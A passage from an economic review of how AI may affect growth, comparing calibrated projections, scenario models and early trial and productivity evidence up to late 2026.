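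The English example is weaker than it looks, because those laws aimed to keep machines from foreigners and encouraged their use at home. The rules that matter most for weak links, such as medical licensing and building codes, limit domestic use and often have powerful defenders. EIG notes that large established firms often use the state to hold off competitors, though it also cites a finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in American business dynamism. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control, which countries observe imperfectly. For hospitals and building sites, a closer parallel may be the regulation of nuclear power, which has restrained that industry for decades.

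The effect of regulation on world growth depends on whether every large economy regulates in the same way. A country that let machines do more would grow faster than the others, and the others would notice. Regulation in a few countries would therefore delay fast growth more than prevent it, unless most governments agreed to hold back and kept to the agreement for decades.

### Spending and demand

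Moll and Imas give several reasons why spending might move away from what machines produce. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully, some services depend on a relationship with a person, and some goods need scarce physical inputs. Jones and Tonetti mention sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Even if robots played sport better, spectators would still want to watch human players.

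Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who predict a strong preference for human-made goods may not have taken seriously how flexible such AI would be. The simulations also suggest that growth can explode without spending on automated work dominating the economy, provided that automation keeps spreading to new tasks. In the version of the computer-industry scenario where human tasks dwindle but never fully disappear, growth explodes while capital's share of income stays a little above a third.

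Automation could also slow growth by weakening consumer demand. In the simplest accounts, there is always enough income to buy what the machines make, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If wages fall, the owners of machines receive the difference and either spend it or invest it, but growth may depend on how much they invest. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output. This would shrink the consumer market that ultimately rewards AI innovation, which would reduce the returns to innovating.

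As worked out in the previous section, growth of 15 percent a year requires investing 60 percent of output. If an economy that invests 25 percent moved to that rate at once, consumption would fall by almost half and take four and a half years to recover, which few societies would choose. A gradual change would avoid the slump but delay the fast growth. The trade-off would be much milder in an economy that needed much less capital per unit of output.

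Layoffs could weaken demand sooner. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why firms might keep cutting jobs even if every manager sees the danger. Suppose ten similar firms share a market. If one firm replaces a worker, it saves $10,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms a total of $15,000 in profit. That firm bears only $1,500 of the loss, so it gains $8,500 while the ten firms together lose $5,000. Every firm has the same incentive, which grows with the number of competitors because each bears a smaller share of the loss.

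The result holds only if AI displaces workers faster than the economy can find them new work. There are early signs of such pressure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a count in which American employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the first nine months of 2026, up from roughly one in twenty in 2025, though a firm may blame AI because it looks better than admitting to weak sales. In their model, a tax on automation would correct the incentive. Lost demand matters less for growth over several decades than over the next ten years because displaced workers have usually found other work eventually, though that is less reassuring if machines can do the new work too.

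### Fragile chains and slow research

Cyber incidents appear on Moll and Imas's list because weak links also make an economy easier to damage. If every task is essential, an attacker needs to disrupt only one. Charles Jones gives the example of a criminal who hacks the financial system with the help of AI that is superhuman at software engineering. He concludes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its risks. A single attack would lower output temporarily without changing the long-run growth rate. Frequent attacks, or the cost of guarding against them, could reduce the gains from AI over the long run.

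Optimists often hope that AI research will remove all the other obstacles. The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begin with a quotation expressing this hope. On this view, robotics may take longer and society may adopt AI slowly, but automating AI research is "enough" because millions of automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems.

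However, research also has weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold the work back. Suppose that half the cost of developing cancer drugs goes to reading, designing and analysing, and the other half to laboratory work and trials on patients. If AI became infinitely productive at the first half, the weak-links formula with σ = 0.5 implies that the field would produce twice as many drugs as before, which would benefit patients enormously but fall far short of explosive growth.

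Ideas might keep getting harder to find even if AI did all the research. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing: AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, "but it would not change what is in the pond". Nature also sets limits that intelligence can't remove. Between 1943 and 2016, the fastest computers became more than a hundred billion times faster, while power plants improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. In an economy that needs both, growth depends more on power plants than on computers, unless someone finds a way to produce the same things with much less energy.

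## Projections from calibrated models: from under a tenth of a point to over twenty percent a year

To turn arguments about weak links and slow adoption into forecasts, economists calibrate models. They choose inputs to match data, or use their best guesses where no data exist, and calculate the result. Their projections of AI's effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 20 percent a year. A few inputs account for most of that spread.

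### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task that makes up 10 percent of the economy's costs becomes 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same workers and machines. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

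The share of tasks affected is the share that AI could do, multiplied by the fraction of those where using AI is profitable. The average cost saving is the saving on labour, multiplied by labour's share of the cost of the affected tasks.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two versions side by side:

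| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those for which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but all the differences point the same way, and together they multiply to ten.

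The largest disagreement is about what AI can do. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities jobs require. A job may draw on many abilities AI has and still contain few tasks AI can take over, so 60 percent was probably too high for the AI of 2024. It may be a better guess for the AI of 2034, which matters more in a ten-year projection.

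For the second input, both papers start from a study of computer vision, which found that at the costs of the time, American firms would save money by using AI in only 23 percent of suitable visual tasks. Acemoglu applies that figure to the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the share to about half after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. Aghion and Bunel's approach is more plausible, since computing is very unlikely to stop getting cheaper for a decade.

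The savings on labour come from experiments with AI assistants. Acemoglu averages gains of 40 percent for analysts and 14 percent for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel use a later figure of 25 percent for customer service and add a 56 percent gain from a study of programmers, which brings the average to 40 percent. A 40 percent gain cuts the labour cost of a task by 40 percent if the worker finishes it in 40 percent less time, but by only 29 percent if the worker gets 40 percent more done in an hour. With a saving of 29 percent, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would fall from 0.68 to about 0.5 points a year.

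Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points when they combine the lowest input values they consider reasonable, and 1.24 points when they combine the highest. The formula therefore gives Acemoglu's estimate when every input is at or near its minimum.

### The 2024 estimates two years later

Both papers assume that AI spreads but does not learn to do new kinds of task. That assumption has become less plausible, yet the estimates have hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of only about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. The TFP figure is slightly below the formula's 0.66 percent because Acemoglu discounts experiments on easy, well-defined tasks. He accepts that something close to artificial general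 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, could bring huge gains, but he doubts that it is near. Aghion and Bunel also repeat an estimate from their 2024 paper, unchanged, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later newspaper commentary with co-authors.

Newer data allow a rough check on Acemoglu's inputs, which imply that AI will be used for 4.6 percent of all work after ten years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of work in the American economy, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The two measures differ in detail, but AI use seems to have reached nearly a third of Acemoglu's ten-year figure in two years, even though adoption usually starts slowly.

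The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Acemoglu's estimate therefore leaves out AI that lets workers do things they could not do before, which he thinks is the larger opportunity. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's contribution to research. They also say their estimate may be too high because a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power and could keep innovative rivals out of the market.

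### Other estimates on the same scale

Aghion and Bunel's other method assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by as much as electricity or digital technology did. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year before the First World War and by 3.1 percent during the spread of electricity from 1921 to 1932, a rise of 1.3 points. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent during the digital boom from 1996 to 2007, a rise of 0.8 points. Aghion and Bunel therefore expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth for a decade. After each boom, growth fell below its pre-boom rate, to 1.4 percent in Europe and 1.0 percent in the United States, partly because of economic crises.

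*Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD, follows the savings through a model of industries that buy from one another. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. It will add more to labour productivity growth, 0.4 to 0.9 points, because higher TFP also leads firms to invest. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.7 points to TFP growth in the United States.

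The Penn Wharton Budget Model research group's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adapts Acemoglu's method. It treats a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), the resulting productivity gain is 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. That is 0.15 percentage points a year in the first decade and about half as much in the next two.

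Haskel and Corrado call the formula-based approach "task accounting" and note that the estimates they reviewed range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. Their own method is based on how fast firms have been investing in software, data and other intangible assets. The abstract of a talk by Haskel, published by MS2Discovery, gives their central estimate as up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

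Most of these studies project that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to annual American growth. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, an extra tenth of a point shortens its doubling time from 35 years to 33, and a full point shortens it to 23.

### The Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. They describe three possible versions of the American economy in 2030 without assigning probabilities to them.

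Their productivity formula is almost the same as Acemoglu's, but they place it in a larger model with investment and unemployment. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. It helps workers with some tasks and replaces them in others. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so every task is essential. In the table, "without AI" means the path the economy would otherwise have followed.

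| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when they do | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
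| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time at that rate | 35 years | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain by 2030. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth.

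Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public web page about the scenarios, describes the extreme case as growth of 15 percent a year and a doubling every 4.5 years. But an economy that grows by 15 percent a year takes 5.0 years to double. The paper measures growth as the change in the logarithm of output. A change of 0.154 over a year is a 16.6 percent rise in output, and at that rate output does double in 4.5 years.

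GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because automation also attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues put capital without AI at 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital would be worth around $66 trillion. Nearly all of it would be added within three and a half years, at about $19 trillion a year, which is more than half of American GDP and around a sixth of the world's. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds strongly to higher returns, because investors worldwide finance computing equipment and builders can finish data centres in a year or two. With a much weaker response, GDP is 21 percent higher instead of 32, and even that requires about $39 trillion of extra capital. It is hard to see how anyone could build that much so quickly, though AI might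 be capable enough for the extreme scenario by 2030.

Growth of 15 percent would also be temporary unless something new sustained it. Suppose AI spread to all cognitive work, but the saving on each task stayed at its 2030 level. The paper's formula then gives a TFP gain of about 30 percent, a little over twice the gain in 2030. At the pace of the extreme scenario, the economy would reach that gain in two to three years. After that, growth would depend on AI getting better at work it already did, or on robots.

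The model includes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also leaves out business cycles, financial crises, catastrophes and political opposition. Laid-off workers in the model don't reduce demand for everyone else's products, so the spending problems from the previous section cannot occur.

The results are also too low because new ideas in the model do not lead to more automation. AI enlarges the economy and therefore the research budget, but even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of this effect a likely lower bound, and say that the model cannot produce the research-driven explosions that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated. Any speed-up from AI systems that improve AI systems has to be assumed in the share of tasks AI can do and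 the savings it brings.

Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people expect AI to transform the economy. Some of the inputs also come from its records of how customers use its model Claude. But readers can change the inputs on the web page and see how the results change. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, although nobody asked them to endorse it. Anthropic reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as little more than a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

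The labour-market results show that a short doubling time does not necessarily make most people richer. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 12 percent and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations rise by a third.

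### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39 percent expected that by then it would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Another 40 percent thought it would never make one.

Because the survey didn't ask about GDP, Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into inputs for the model, which they could do in full for 3,259 people. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent a year, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's web page gives the GDP figure as 10 percent. For the middle half of respondents, growth was between 3 and 10 percent.

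This result depends heavily on the wording of one question. People in cognitive occupations typically expected AI to master six of eight listed tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues convert to 71 percent of cognitive work. But when asked about their own jobs, the same people gave a median estimate that AI would be able to do the work that takes up 27 percent of their hours. Using that answer instead would put the share of all tasks AI affects at 17 percent, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI can do, or they may judge it more accurately than listed tasks they know less well, such as bookkeeping and contract law.

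### GATE: growth above 20 percent

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is Epoch AI's model of the world economy. It combines a standard growth model with a description of how AI develops. Each year the economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. Investment in AI pays for more chips, better chips and better algorithms. As a result, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and there are more AI workers to do them. The AI workers raise output, which pays for further investment.

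With its default inputs, the GATE model projects growth of more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. At 20 percent growth, the world economy doubles every 3.8 years. The projection depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that AI labour can multiply much faster than the human population. Another is that tasks substitute for one another fairly well. GATE's default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use, though a much lower value rarely stops growth from accelerating.

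GATE also assumes that investors see the potential gains and act on them at once. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could generate much of that income under full automation, so it makes sense to spend enormous sums to reach it sooner. In the simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced at the time, was a $500 billion commitment.

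Finally, nothing slows adoption in GATE, because the model leaves out the time firms need to reorganise, the separate need for robots to do physical work, and firms with the market power to restrict supply.

Epoch AI tested some of these assumptions by adding three obstacles to growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, projected growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The first two obstacles reduced initial AI investment only from 24 to 15 percent of world output.

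The gap between the $25 trillion of investment that GATE's simulation begins with and actual investment is the best evidence about how far to trust the model. Epoch AI takes the gap as a sign that the world may be investing too little, but admits that the model may miss something investors can see. The second explanation is more likely, since investors have strong reason to look for gains that large. Because almost nobody made those investments, the simulation's dates, such as 2027 for growth of 23 percent, have little value as forecasts.

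The link between the share of tasks automated and the growth rate may be more reliable than the projected dates. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work people used to do (50 percent of tasks, 60 percent of the time), and growth is 15 percent. In GATE, growth is above 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Both models give double-digit growth at a similar degree of automation, though they differ in many ways. In the modest Anthropic scenario, AI does only 4 percent of the work by 2030. The main disagreement is therefore about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

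GATE also leaves out some sources of growth. It assumes that total factor productivity does not improve and that AI software cannot become vastly better without more chips and a larger economy. Some AI researchers therefore consider the model far too cautious.

### Which of these gains would last

Nearly all of the projections describe level effects. The table sorts them by what happens once firms have finished adopting AI.

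| Projection | Size of the gain | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.66% over ten years | Level effect |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035, 3% by 2055 | Level effect that arrives ever more slowly |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 points of TFP growth a year for ten years | Level effect |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP growth a year for ten years | Level effect, plus a growth effect of unknown size |
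| Haskel and Corrado | Up to 1 point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States | Growth effect, while investment in software and data keeps rising |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP up 32% by 2030 | Level effect |
| GATE | Growth above 20% a year | Growth effect, while AI labour can keep multiplying |

Aghion and Bunel state that growth will return to its old rate once the whole economy has adopted AI. They add that AI's contribution to research could raise the growth rate permanently, but do not try to estimate by how much. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, even that contribution raises only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, because ideas get harder to find.

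A small estimate from task accounting is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because the method cannot produce one. GATE, by contrast, contains a feedback loop that can keep growth high, as do the simulations by Jones and Tonetti and by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. How far its projections can be trusted depends on whether that loop works in reality as it does in the equations.

### From the United States to the world

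Most of these projections cover only the United States. If American growth rose from 2 to 15 percent and other countries kept growing at their present pace, world growth at market exchange rates would rise from 2.9 to 6.3 percent, and the world economy would double in 11 years instead of 24. At purchasing-power parity, where the United States makes up only about 14.5 percent of world output, growth would rise from 3.4 to 5.3 percent, and the doubling time would fall from 21 years to 13.

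The effect would increase as the United States became a larger share of the world economy. After ten years at 15 percent, it would produce about half of world output at market exchange rates, and world growth would be above 9 percent even if growth elsewhere had not sped up.

How much other countries gain matters more than these weights. Filippucci and colleagues expect gains in other G7 economies to be up to 50 percent smaller than in the United States. On Haskel and Corrado's figures, Europe gains about 30 percent as much as the United States. The table shows world growth at market exchange rates, starting from 2.9 percent, if the rest of the world gained either 50 or 30 percent as much as the United States.

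| American growth | Others gain nothing | Others gain 30% as much | Others gain half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (modest) | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 5.4% (substantial) | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 15% (extreme) | 6.3% | 9.2% | 11.1% |

If other countries gain more than about a third as much as the United States, together they add more to world growth than the United States does. Both rates come from comparisons among rich economies. Poorer countries, which produce most of world output at purchasing-power parity, may gain less at first because they have fewer office jobs for AI to affect. But they might catch up faster than they did with earlier technologies, since a firm can use an AI system over the internet without building one.

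Projections for the whole world are rarer. A 2025 review by BNP Paribas describes one in which AI raises world GDP by 4 percent over ten years, or by 1.3 percent if adoption is partial. These gains would add about 0.4 or 0.13 percentage points a year to world growth over that decade.

An American boom could also reduce growth in other countries before AI began to raise it. The extreme Anthropic scenario depends on investors around the world financing American computing. If they put anything like an extra $19 trillion a year into the United States, much less would be left for factories, roads and power stations elsewhere.

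## What experiments and national accounts show so far

Projections of AI's effect on growth depend heavily on experiments that compare people doing the same task with and without AI. Most of them find gains of 15 to 50 percent, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). But American output per hour grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to its average since 1947. One reason is that people still use AI for only a small part of their work. Even in software, where AI is most advanced, much of the gain is lost before the product is finished.

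### Trials of single tasks

The nonprofit METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has also run two randomised trials with programmers (METR 2026). In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI. The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers who returned from the first trial finished 18 percent sooner with AI, and 47 new ones finished 4 percent sooner, but both margins of error include zero.

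METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Such trials will get harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

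A much larger trial tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, AI sorted the examinations into those that needed one reader and those that needed two.

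Breast cancer screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. At that rate, the same radiologists could read nearly 80 percent more examinations. But somebody still has to take the images, and every extra cancer found leads to more biopsies and operations.

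Trials of AI tutors have had conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils usually gain in a year. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 30 instructors at an American university, where access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Perhaps a tutor helps most where a teacher directs its use or where other help is scarce. Any effect on GDP would come mainly after the students start work.

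All these trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they measure its effect on the level of output rather than on the growth rate. If a tool eventually raises output by 2 percent and adoption takes ten years, annual growth rises by 0.2 percentage points for that decade. It then falls back unless another improvement of the same size follows, and no single trial can show whether one will.

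Trials can also understate AI's effect. They time people on work they would have done anyway, so they miss projects that nobody would have attempted without AI. They also miss jobs that AI does alone, because there is no worker to time.

### From lines of code to finished software

Several larger studies follow programmers in their normal jobs, without random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compares Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in early January 2026 with colleagues who never did. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than expected from the comparison. The gain was still 20 percent in March and April.

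Engineers who choose to adopt a new tool may differ from those who don't. But when Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran their analysis as if the adopters had started in October 2025, they found no effect, which suggests that the two groups had been following similar trends. Microsoft sells such tools, and a merged pull request may contain anything from a new product to a corrected typo.

Demirer and colleagues matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much more developers produced after adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

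| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 × |
| Files changed | 3.9 × |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 × |
| Pull requests | 2.5 × |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 × |
| Releases to users | 1.3 × |

Even the extra releases may have little value. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

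This pattern fits the theory of weak links. AI writes the code, but people still review it, decide what to release and maintain it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. If writing code were half the cost of making software, the gain under the weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.25 would be at most 26 percent, even if code became free.

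The increases in code are probably much smaller in most firms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all, using data on 718 firms with 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Coding agents raised commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Demirer and colleagues found increases several times larger, partly because they counted only people who use the tools, while a firm that has adopted AI employs many who don't. Enthusiasts with their own projects may also gain more than employees.

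Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms completed and put into use. That number rose slightly, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they can rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks had not become bigger either. Agents created a queue at code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for changes.

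Data from companies that sell software for monitoring programmers suggest further drawbacks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites one such company, Faros AI, which tracks 22,000 developers. By May 2026, review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than individual output. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes another company's report, in which more than 500 developers merged 27 percent more pull requests but also made 20 percent more commits outside their normal hours. If people produce more partly by working longer, output per hour rises less than total output.

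The effect on GDP is even smaller, because software makes up only about 2 percent of the American economy. If every developer released 30 percent more software and each release were worth as much as before, GDP would rise by about 0.6 percent. That is 0.15 percentage points a year over the four years since autocomplete tools became common. If software output had risen by 12 percent, the largest increase consistent with Chen and Stratton's figures, the gain would be less than half as large.

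### Research

AI could have a much larger effect if it sped up research, because better technology raises output everywhere. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. If a scientist who works 45 hours a week now does the same work in 38, research effort has in effect risen by 18 percent. With economy-wide returns to research of about one third, technology would eventually be 6 percent more advanced than otherwise. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add 0.3 percentage points a year to technology growth.

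That calculation is generous because it takes the scientists' own estimates at face value, and METR has found such estimates unreliable among programmers. It also assumes that the saved hours go to whatever is slowing research. But many scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as earlier stages of research get easier, bottlenecks move to later ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI is not yet good at still limit discovery.

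In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Nearly all the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but these scientists had signed up for an AI plan.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 400 social scientists received two months of free access to Anthropic's coding agent, starting in March 2026. After six months, they had started 14 percent more data projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the second result is weak evidence about the long run. The two groups also used AI to a similar extent, with 34 percent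 of those given free access using it to clean data, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The effect of switching from no AI to a coding agent may therefore have been much larger than 14 percent.

Mathematics has advanced fastest. The blogger djbinder (2026) calculates in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people and machines settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months during a wave of AI results in 2026, more than in 1992–2025 combined. One advantage is that computers can check formal proofs, so mathematics avoids the review queue that slows programmers and the laboratory work that slows biologists.

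Almost none of this progress appears directly in GDP, because proofs aren't sold. Statisticians count research as investment, but they value unsold results at the cost of producing them. If a proof that once took a hundred years of mathematicians' time now takes a few days of computing, measured research output per proof falls. The proof's value will show up in GDP only if somebody later uses it to make a better or cheaper product, which can take decades and, for many theorems, never happens.

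### American productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, covers the American economy outside farms and government up to the end of September.

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 | 32 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | 47 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 30 |
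| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 29 |

Since 2019, U.S. productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. The digital boom of 1996–2007 brought a rise of the same size. But the timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the recent rise. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and before many firms used it. Productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. In the following year, as AI use spread, it grew 2.4 percent. Other possible causes include a wave of new businesses and changes in how people worked after the pandemic.

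By a rough calculation, AI may have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth since the beginning of 2023. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all American work by mid-2026. If AI cut the labour needed for that work by 30 percent, output per hour was about 0.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Even if the whole gain had arrived in the past year, it would account for only a sixth of that year's productivity growth.

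An effect of that size is too small to detect in the data. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from 3.6 percent. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that the change followed an upward revision of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Productivity growth was 2.1 percent in the second quarter, and the full-year figure implies an average of about 1.3 percent in the two quarters before that. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annual growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, a correction larger than AI's likely contribution, mainly because Americans had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

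Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year, so machines do not yet seem to be speeding up physical production as a whole. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Either automation or greater market power among large firms could explain such a fall.

The evidence on jobs is mixed too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar falls, but they were largely unrelated to which firms had adopted AI. Chen and Stratton found no effect on total employment in the firms they studied.

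### How much of growth is AI investment?

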